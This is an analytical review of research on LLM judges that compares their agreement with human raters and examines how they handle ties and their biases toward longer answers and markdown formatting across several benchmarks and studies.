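The judges all used one simple prompt, and adding details about Rwandan guidelines might have narrowed the gap. The wording of the criteria may matter too. Williams and colleagues point to OpenAI's HealthBench, in which clinicians wrote specific yes-or-no criteria for each case, such as whether the answer gives the dosage of a medicine. GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria that OpenAI evaluated.

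Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on documents that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items, including research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and clinical reviews. They tested seven models, one of them with and without extended reasoning. Each judge worked with no help, with a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), with reference material, or with both.

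Agreement with the experts averaged 56.4% over all these combinations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two documents. The highest figure was 67.4%, for Qwen3-Max with reference material. Some of the shortfall does not reflect disagreement about quality, because the researchers counted a verdict as wrong if a document was too long for the judge or the judge refused to assess it. They also counted a verdict as wrong if the judge gave two documents equal scores and the experts preferred one.

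Other errors were clear misjudgements. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered software and general methods, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 overall, while the human score was 5.87.

### How much of the gap is human disagreement?

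Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, a judge can agree with at most 70% of them, by choosing A.

A benchmark's ceiling is the average, across all its items, of the share of people who chose the most common verdict. If people split 90 to 10 on 60 pairs and 60 to 40 on the other 40 pairs, the ceiling is (60 × 90% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 78%. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time is therefore 10 points below the highest possible score, even though it is 32 points below 100%.

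Researchers can estimate this ceiling only if several people rate each item independently. *PRIMEAPE* has one annotator per pair, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 68.8% and 100% is judge error.

As a rough answer, Williams and colleagues report an average weighted kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician in the Rwandan data, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. Most of the judge's shortfall from perfect agreement is therefore also present between clinicians, even though their discussions had already removed the largest differences.

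Judges agreed more with one another than with people. Kappa between judges was 0.53 in the Rwandan study. In *PRIMEAPE*, it was 0.46 among the five best judges, compared with 0.28 between those judges and people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. This suggests that judges share tendencies that people lack, and it helps explain why a majority vote of the five did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Part of the difference may come from annotators' mistakes and individual tastes, though, since these affect agreement between judges and people but not agreement among judges.

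Averaging many human ratings removes much of the variation between individuals. In the toxicity test, judges had an alpha above 0.9 with the combined rating of 15 people, while alpha among the people was 0.68. A judge can therefore predict the average opinion well even when individuals disagree.

Some judge errors are measurable without human labels. If a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, at least one verdict is wrong. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept 64.8% of their verdicts after a swap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86.8%.

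A judge's scores can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each answer from the same judge, with some sampling randomness. At least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. Repeated runs were more stable in the Rwandan study, with a weighted kappa of 0.90, but that measure gives little weight to small differences.

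A consistent judge can still disagree with people. On the creative writing pairs in LongJudgeBench, Kimi K2.6 contradicted itself only 10.6% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, but it matched the human preference in 55.9% of cases.

Much simpler methods can sometimes match an LLM judge at predicting which answer people prefer. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They scored a sample of the answers on nine features, such as completeness and grammar, and fitted a linear model to predict the preferred answer from the differences in these scores. The model performed about as well as leading LLM judges. Many of the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which are noisy, so both methods may have been close to the highest accuracy the data allowed. Both may also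 have missed the same things, because language models supplied several of the feature scores.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

The ceiling assumes that each person has one opinion, but a person may find two ratings equally reasonable. For such items, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters tick every reasonable option. The later version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), explains how a forced choice can distort the comparison between people and judges.

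Suppose 100 people are asked whether a comment is toxic. Of these, 40 think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 30 think both are. If the last group has to pick one answer and picks "no", the result is 60 to 40 for "no". Suppose a judge, asked many times, rates the same answers as reasonable in the same proportions but picks "yes" whenever both are, so its result is 70 to 30 for "yes". A standard validation would record a disagreement, even though the judge and the people rate the answers the same way.

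Collecting more forced choices does not solve the problem. A 60 to 40 split could also come from 60 people who consider only "no" reasonable and 40 who consider only "yes" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' underlying opinions can be recovered only if the form has an answer for every combination of reasonable options. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when they consider both answers reasonable.

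Researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual accuracy and toxicity. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when raters had to pick one option. When raters could tick several, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small.

Ratings with several options also let the user of the judge decide what to do with borderline cases. A content moderator might remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while someone studying online debate might want to keep such comments.

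### Easy subjective items and hard checkable ones

Judges can agree closely with people on subjective criteria. Sentiment has no answer key, but judges came within 0.37 points of the human ratings on average. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, judges scored clinical summaries with a validated rubric, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators (1 is perfect agreement). The Rwandan study also concerns medicine, so the field alone does not determine how well a judge does.

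Checkable items can also be hard. In one part of LongJudgeBench, judges decide whether the final answer of a long solution is correct. Without a reference answer, they were right on 54.9% of these items on average, slightly below their 57.7% agreement with people on creative writing. With a reference answer, they were right on 81.7%. The first two figures are only roughly comparable, because the judges judged a single answer in one task and chose between two in the other.

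According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people on writing and role play as often as people agreed with one another, but did less well on maths and reasoning. In *PRIMEAPE*, the best judge scored lower on truthfulness than on relevance, even though truthfulness is easier to check.

A judge needs a clear standard as well as the knowledge to apply it. On one set of research reports in LongJudgeBench, a rubric raised average agreement with the experts from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, agreement was about 58% with or without a rubric, probably because style and emotional effect are hard to reduce to a list of criteria.

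## Do judges recognise when two answers are equally good?

Judges often fail to tell whether two answers are equally good. In pairwise judging, they rarely declare a tie, even on pairs that people consider equal. They often give two answers the same score in pointwise judging, but many of those pairs differ in quality.

Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Recognising that two answers are equally good is harder when the texts differ.

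### Ties in pairwise judging

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with 5,103 user votes from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. All the votes were on conversations with a single question. Users picked no winner in 31.9% of the pairs, calling 20.5% a tie and 11.4% "both bad". GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% a tie.

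GPT-4.1's instructions were to declare a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two bad answers with different mistakes would not meet these criteria, which may explain part of the gap.

A rough estimate from the published counts is that GPT-4.1 declared a tie on about 9% of the pairs that users had tied (142 of roughly 1,620) and named a winner on the other 91%. Users picked a winner on about 3,475 other pairs. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner on 2,298 of these and the other answer on 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties. It declared about 217 ties in all, so about 142 were on pairs that users had also tied.

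GPT-4.1 declared few ties, but users agreed with about two-thirds of them, twice the share expected if it had placed them at random.

A single user's vote for a tie does not prove that two answers are equally good. The share of ties also depends on what people are asked, and in *PRIMEAPE* it differs widely between criteria.

The researchers also tried judging answers by counting facts. GPT-4.1 listed about 12 facts that a good answer to each question should contain, then checked which of them each answer supported. A program declared a tie if the two answers' scores differed by at most 0.07. This method recognised about a third of the ties that users had declared, but mainly because the researchers had used the same votes to choose a threshold that would produce that share. It picked the users' winner 54% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.1's direct verdicts.

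### Ties in pointwise judging

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies judges used for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to one question, a judge scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. If several answers share the top score, a program picks one of them at random.

The main test, a best-of-n study, used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg determined which answer was better using an "oracle", a quality label between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset. Landesberg describes these labels as a proxy for true quality and does not say whether people or a stronger model assigned them. An earlier study of Arena questions, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), used an oracle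 that cost 16 times as much as the judge. In the best-of-n study, a choice counts as right if it matches the oracle label, which is weaker evidence than a checked answer.

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the oracle labels were identical in 16.1%. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, but this does not fully explain the ties. If it had chosen among 20 scores at random and equally often, two answers would have matched only 5% of the time. For each question, it must have given most answers one of a few scores.

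These ties matter because they leave the selection to chance. Suppose the oracle labels of four answers are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score will end up with an average quality of about 0.74, although an answer worth 0.90 was available. Landesberg measures the loss with a quantity called recovery:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

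Each term is the average oracle label of the answers picked that way. A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

A standard validation could easily have missed this. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the oracle labels looked moderate across all answers (0.47), but it was only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between questions, so higher GPT-5 scores on questions that all the models answered well could raise the overall correlation on their own.

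Landesberg also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 questions:

| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Right when scores differed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate when they gave answers different scores. But GPT-5.2 gave equal scores less than half as often as Claude Sonnet 4, which probably explains much of its higher recovery. The comparison would also favour GPT-5.2 if a related model had produced the oracle labels.

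The number of ties also depends on how many times the judge scores each answer. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score answers from 1 to 10. Scores tied in 20.4% of cases with one score per answer, but in only 4.5% when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer. The answers were the same both times, so the tie rate reflects the scoring method as well as the answers.

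### When the judge compares the tied answers directly

Equal scores may mean that GPT-5 could not tell the answers apart. Landesberg tested this by having it compare 7,000 pairs directly. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable". Ties fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9% with direct comparison, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

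In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the oracle preferred one. When it compared the two answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the oracle labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

GPT-5's choices matched the oracle more often than the roughly half expected if it could not tell these answers apart, so it could often detect a difference that its scores did not show. Two answers with the same score may therefore differ in quality, and even the judge that scored them might not call them equal.

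About 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs had equal scores, and the oracle rated one answer higher in roughly 87% of those. That share depends on how finely the oracle measures quality. Labels of 0.70 and 0.69 count as a preference, but a reader might well consider the two answers equal.

This result does not show that pairwise judging recognises real ties. On about 520 pairs, both GPT-5's scores and the oracle labels were tied. GPT-5 declared about 273 ties in the direct comparisons, but about 77 of these were among the 3,662 pairs where the oracle labels favoured one answer. Even if all the other ties fell on the 520 tied pairs, GPT-5 named a winner in at least 60% of those pairs. The prompt discouraged ties, which probably contributed to this.

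Direct comparison does not always lead to a better selection either. In a stricter test, the judge compared all six possible pairs among four answers. On 100 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with direct comparison. On 40 questions, GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. The samples are small, and the 40 questions were probably unusual, since GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was only 21.0% in the main test. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 questions, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with direct comparison, but almost none of those questions had all six comparisons.

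### Verdicts that change with the order

Some researchers, including Krumdick and colleagues, record a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, as Zheng and colleagues had suggested.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, applied this rule to relevance assessment, in which a judge decides which of two passages better answers a search query. They paired passages that people had given different grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, chose between the passages and could not declare a tie. Their choice changed with the order of the passages in 23.8% to 45.4% of the pairs, depending on the model and the set of queries.

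People had graded one passage higher in every pair, so these figures don't measure whether judges recognise ties. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was not relevant, the choice changed in nearly a third of cases.

The rule is a poor test for ties, as two extreme cases show. If a judge always picks the first answer, swapping the order changes its choice on every pair, so the rule records 100% ties whatever the quality of the answers. The rule records no ties for a judge that always picks the longer answer, even when the two answers are equally good, because that judge never changes its choice.

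Yu and colleagues interpret a changed choice as a sign that the model rates both passages as equally relevant. This is plausible in some cases, since the choice changed more often when the human grades were closer. But in about 75% of the pairs with a changed choice, the model gave its pick a probability above 95% in both orders. If the model had rated the passages as equal, those probabilities should have been closer to 50%.

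However, these probabilities are a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. In one of Landesberg's tests, the judge gave answer A an average probability of 98% on a group of pairs, but the oracle preferred A in only 61% of them. An operator therefore cannot rely on low confidence to find ties the judge missed.

How a study counts inconsistent verdicts also greatly affects the accuracy it reports. On one set of queries, Qwen3-8B picked the better passage in both orders on 50.6% of the pairs, picked the worse one in both orders on 4.0%, and changed its choice with the order on the other 45.4%. Excluding the pairs where it changed its choice raises its accuracy from 50.6% to 92.7%.

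### Agreement figures that leave out ties

The best-known agreement figure for LLM judges, 85%, also leaves out ties. It comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, and covers the 859 votes on first-turn MT-Bench questions where both GPT-4 and the person named a winner. When they counted ties and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes. Agreement between two people was 81% without ties and 63% with them.

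The two figures for GPT-4 give an estimate of its agreement with people on the 484 votes that the higher figure excludes. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 886 votes in total, and in about 730 of those both named a winner. In the other 156 or so, both declared a tie, so they agreed on about 32% of the 484. The same calculation gives about 27% for agreement between two people. People therefore had just as much trouble agreeing on ties, so the low figure is not evidence of a weakness specific to GPT-4.

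Leaving out ties can also make judges look more alike than they are. The table shows how often three judges agreed with users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 shrinks from ten points to four when ties are left out. The weaker judges produced more ties and inconsistent verdicts, so more of their votes were excluded (last column).

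Other tests contain no ties. Each pair in JudgeBench, for instance, has one correct and one incorrect answer, so it cannot show how a judge handles two correct ones.

RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models and judges, includes a set of questions called Ties, but two papers from 2026 leave it out. Lail and Markham explain that it "uses a different evaluation protocol". Yue, Wu and colleagues write in *Beyond Rubrics* that it "does not fit our evaluation setting". That leaves them with 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 questions. They use 500 to develop their method and 1,263 to test it. For each question, the judge has to pick the one good answer over three worse ones.

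The omission is understandable, because testing whether a judge can find the single best answer requires questions that have one. But as a result, the highest accuracies in the two papers, 85.8% and 86.8%, do not measure how the judges handle ties. Lail and Markham also count a tie for the top score as an error. This is fair on questions with one best answer, but a developer who tunes a judge on such questions has a reason to eliminate ties and no way to notice if the judge stops recognising real ones.

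## Which answer do judges pick when quality is equal?

When two answers are equally good but a judge still picks one, it usually picks the longer answer or the one with more formatting. This preference varies in strength with the judge, the prompt and the task, and it can reverse in translation tasks.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured the preference for longer answers in seven languages. When a person called a pair of answers a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average. A judge that ignored length would do so about 50% of the time. The figure was 53.6% in Yoruba, 79.4% in Spanish and between 65% and 75% in the other five.

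### What the ties were about

Annotators declared about 5,800 ties across the five criteria. Nearly two-thirds were on safety or truthfulness, and only about 300 were on overall quality. The judges picked the longer answer at a similar rate on every criterion, from 65.9% on naturalness to 69.9% on relevance, with 68.5% on safety. The overall rate of 68.7% therefore doesn't come mainly from safety ties, which would be weak evidence on their own because two harmless answers can differ greatly in other ways.

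A judge's verdict on one criterion might still have influenced its verdict on another, since it assessed all five in one reply. For example, a judge that preferred the longer answer overall might also have called it safer. This cannot explain why the judges picked the longer answer 69.5% of the time when people declared a tie on overall quality. However, that figure gives each language equal weight, even though people declared only four such ties in Hindi and five each in French and Spanish.

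The longer answers may also have had merits that the labels missed. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a second might have noticed an extra example or a clearer explanation. When annotators named a winner, they picked the longer answer about 70% of the time (a rough estimate from the published averages). A judge that noticed small advantages in the pairs that annotators called ties could therefore pick the longer answer 68.7% of the time without any bias.

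A fairer test compares LLM judges with people on the same pairs. The judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%. A tie counts as half a choice for each answer.

Part of this gap may simply reflect how rarely judges declare ties. Suppose a person and a judge both pick the longer answer in 70% of the pairs where they name a winner. The person calls half of all pairs a tie, and the judge calls only a quarter a tie:

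person: 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 70% = 60%

judge: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 70% = 65%

The judge appears to favour length more, although its preference is the same whenever it picks a winner. These invented figures are close to the real ones, so the average gap is weak evidence that judges prefer longer answers more strongly.

The results for naturalness are harder to explain by the judges declaring fewer ties, because that would not create a preference for length where none existed. People had almost no preference in either English, where they favoured the longer answer 49.9% of the time, or Norwegian. The judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did, by 14.4 points in English and 15.0 points in Norwegian.

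On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that content varies along with length in these pairs, so this pattern does not show that length itself was the cause.

Answer length also depends on which model wrote the answer. In all six languages other than English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average. Its Norwegian answers averaged 395 words, compared with 137 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge that favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers for some other reason would therefore appear to favour long ones. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini also favoured its own answers, which may have inflated its result, the highest of the twelve judges at 11.3 points above people.

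### Making an answer longer on purpose

*Judging the Judges* (Sadman Kabir Soumik, 2026) avoids most of these problems with a controlled test that starts from one answer and changes its length. It shares its main title with the 2024 paper on guidelines for human graders.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. It then expanded each answer, with the aim of adding detail and elaboration but no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. Five judges compared the two versions of each answer and could declare a tie, which Soumik treated as the correct verdict. The score for length bias is:

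b = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

A score of +1 means the judge always picked the longer answer, and −1 means it always picked the shorter one. A score of 0 can mean that it declared only ties or that it picked each equally often.

Soumik tried several prompts. The simple one was a request for a verdict with reasons. The step-by-step one was an instruction to analyse the answers before deciding. The combined one added a list of scoring criteria to that analysis. Soumik ran it twice, once with the answers in each order, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

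| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the simple prompt, three judges preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 had a slight preference for the shorter one. The paper describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but 50 pairs are too few to support that. The 95% margin of error for the score is approximately:

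margin = 1.96 × √((d − b²) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the share on which the judge named a winner. If Claude never declared a tie, d is 1 and the margin is 1.96 × √((1 − 0.0144) / 50), or about 0.28, so its score could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.40 to +0.16. Without ties, a score of −0.12 means a split of 28 to 22, which 50 flips of a fair coin could easily produce.

Ties would shrink the margin of error, but Soumik does not report how many Claude declared on these pairs. The −0.12 would be clearly below zero only if Claude had declared a tie on about 80% of them. With the same prompt, Claude declared a tie on 24% of 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

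Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of +0.24 is also borderline, with a range from −0.03 to +0.51 if it declared no ties. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro have scores clearly above zero.

The prompt may have reversed two judges' preferences. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Some of this could be chance, but all ten scores with the two longer prompts are positive. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer seem more thorough.

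An earlier version of the paper reported that all five judges preferred concise answers. That version scored answers by position rather than length, and the "expanded" answer was the shorter one in 16 of the 50 pairs. The revised version counts words and reports the scores above, but its list of main claims still includes the old finding.

Those 16 pairs remain in the data, so the original answer is sometimes longer than the elaborated version. No human checked that the two versions were equally good. A 64-word answer to a coding question might leave out a useful explanation, and a reader could reasonably prefer the elaborated version even if it added no new facts.

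Soumik also tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when it is better. Each of 25 further pairs contained a full answer and a copy with the end cut off, leaving about 40% of it. The full answers averaged 485 words. With the simple prompt, Llama picked the full answer in 88% of the pairs, GPT-4o in 96% and the other three judges in all of them.

Claude and GPT-4o recognised the more complete answer, so their scores near zero in the main test do not come from a general dislike of long answers. The result is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 100%.

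### Markdown against plain prose

Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of these judges. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs with the same content, one version in markdown (text marked up with headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose when judges used the simple prompt.

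| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Facts | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

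Claude showed no clear preference for longer answers, but on maths and factual questions it picked the markdown version every time. A judge can therefore favour one surface feature without favouring another. Llama alone scored higher for length (+0.44) than for markdown (+0.40), contrary to the paper's claim that formatting mattered more than length for every model.

Position could not have produced these scores, because the judges saw the answers in both orders. When the two answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04.

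The preference was strongest on technical questions and weakest on creative writing. Headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow but would look odd in a short story, so some of the preference might reflect a real advantage for the reader. The topic scores are rough, though, because each comes from only ten pairs of answers, each judged in both orders.

Soumik checked this explanation with a small study of people. He and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. He excluded a third person's answers because that person had picked the first response every time. The two readers preferred markdown in 57% of their choices. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

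On the same 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama picked prose only 3% of the time, so it almost always picked markdown when it named a winner. Its preference here is more one-sided than its average of +0.40 over all 50 pairs in both orders, perhaps because of the particular pairs or the order used.

Two readers, one of them the researcher, are too few to establish how much people in general like markdown. Given the small sample, Soumik puts the upper end of the range for people's preference for markdown at about 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are well above that, Claude is moderately above it, and Llama is only slightly above it. The judges' near-unanimity is more telling, because the two readers could not agree on which version was better.

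### When the shorter answer wins

In machine translation, some automatic scoring systems tend to score shorter text higher. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied four systems that score a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. Two, MetricX-24 QE and CometKiwi, are models trained for this task. The other two are LLM judges that use Gemini 2.5 to list errors and rate their severity.

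To test the two trained systems, the researchers created pairs of equally good translations. A language model rephrased existing translations between English and ten other languages, and the researchers paired a shorter version with a longer one. An automatic check removed pairs that were nearly identical or that clearly differed in quality. Two bilingual raters then reviewed each remaining pair and kept it only if both considered the quality unchanged. This check of equal quality is stricter than the one in *PRIMEAPE*.

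CometKiwi scored the shorter translation higher in 60.4% of pairs translated into English and 50.4% of pairs translated from English. For MetricX, the figures were 51.7% and 56.0%. Each average covers more than 800 pairs, so its margin of error is between 3 and 4 percentage points. CometKiwi therefore clearly favored shorter translations only when the translation was into English, and MetricX only when it was from English.

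The averages don't show the large differences between languages. CometKiwi favoured the shorter version in 75.7% of translations from Japanese into English, while MetricX favoured the longer version in 56.0% of translations from Chinese. CometKiwi's preference was often stronger when the difference in length was larger. For Korean into English, it picked the shorter version in 92.0% of the 25 pairs in which the longer one had 20 to 40 extra tokens.

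The researchers did not run this paired test on the LLM judges. They tested all four systems on professional translations that they assumed were error-free, starting with one segment of a document (one or two sentences) and adding the next segments until there were five. An ideal judge would give the same score at every length, because the added segments were as good as the first.

Scores were lower for five segments than for one. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 1.8 to 8.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a direct prompt, depending on the language. It was 1.7 to 5.3 points for the other Gemini judge, whose prompt also included worked examples, and 1.5 to 8.0 points for the trained systems.

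Zhang and colleagues argue that the largest score drops are too big to be explained by small mistakes, although longer texts offer more chances for them and even professional translations may contain a few. On their scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so a drop of 8.5 points equals about two minor errors in a text that should have none.

The form of the task may explain part of the difference from *PRIMEAPE*. A judge looking for the more helpful answer can count extra material as a benefit, while a judge listing errors has more text to find errors in. The test does not prove this, because the original text got longer along with the translation, and the judge never chose between a long and a short version of the same passage.

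The researchers traced MetricX's bias to its training data, where perfect scores became rarer as texts grew longer, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased. When the researchers trained the model to predict errors in proportion to length, its scores fell less on passages of more than three segments. Giving MetricX a reference translation also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

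### Do people like long answers as much as judges do?

People's preference for longer answers is also an old finding. In 2023, Saito and colleagues reported that both human annotators and language models preferred longer texts, and Zheng and colleagues described verbosity bias in LLM judges. By 2024, Dubois and colleagues had proposed a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

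*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with three LLM judges on spoken conversation. Speech models replied to users over several turns, and the people and judges chose the better of two replies. The table shows how often each preferred the reply that lasted longer.

| Who chose | Longer reply | Shorter reply | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | +12.9 |
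| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | +14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | +17.3 |

In a study by Du and colleagues, Qwen-Omni-Turbo picked the longer reply 2.1 percentage points more often than people did, which is within the margin of error of about 3.4 points. GPT-4o Realtime was even closer to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer reply 4.5 points less often than people did, a difference larger than the margin. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue length, comparing 17.3 points for judges with 12.9 for people, but the 17.3 is the result for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone.

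These pairs were not matched for quality, so the longer reply may often have been better. Du and colleagues found that very short replies scored badly, but that length beyond a certain minimum added little. A moderate preference for the longer reply would be reasonable if many of the shorter ones were too brief to answer the question. People and LLM judges may also have heard different pairs.

In *PRIMEAPE*, whether the judges favoured longer answers more than people did depended on the language. On overall quality, annotators favoured the longer answer in 86.7% of the Hindi pairs and 58.3% of the Norwegian pairs. The judges favoured it less often than the annotators in Hindi, by 6.4 points, and more often in Norwegian, by 9.5 points. The same judges can therefore seem to favour length too much or too little, depending on the annotators and answers used in the comparison.

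Where the standard is correctness, a preference for the longer of two correct answers is an error even if every reader shares it.

### How general is the preference for length?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a judge in all four studies, but the effect of answer length on its choices varied too much between them to summarize in a single figure.

| Task | Study | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers from different models | Mikhailov and colleagues | Favoured the longer answer 2.8 points more often than people |
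| A short answer and an expanded version | *Judging the Judges* | Preferred the longer answer (+0.40) |
| Spoken replies | Du and colleagues | Picked the longer reply 4.5 points less often than people |
| Translations with segments added | Zhang and colleagues | Lowered its score by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100 |

The rows use different measures, so we can compare the direction of their effects but not the size. The model tended to favor the longer of two written answers, especially when one was an expansion of the other. It favored length less than people did when it compared speech, and it marked down longer translations when its task was to find errors.

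Judges that agree better with people do not always have a weaker preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE*, the three judges that agreed best with people favoured length only slightly more than people did: Qwen3-32B by 2.2 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.8 and GPT-5 by 3.7. The three weakest judges were also close to people, ranging from 2.0 points below them to 1.8 above. Two judges in between, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were 9.9 and 8.9 points above people.

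The weak judges' low figures probably reflect inconsistency more than fairness. In 45.7% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B picked whichever answer came first in both orders. It therefore picked the longer answer once and the shorter one once, which pulls its average towards 50% regardless of any preference for length. Without the three weakest judges, the average excess over people rises from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

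A judge's preference for longer answers can be close to people's on average but differ in a particular language. GPT-5 favoured the longer answer 4.4 points less often than people did in English but 12.4 points more often in Spanish. The Spanish figure is less certain because the benchmark has only 86 Spanish pairs, compared with 1,242 in English.

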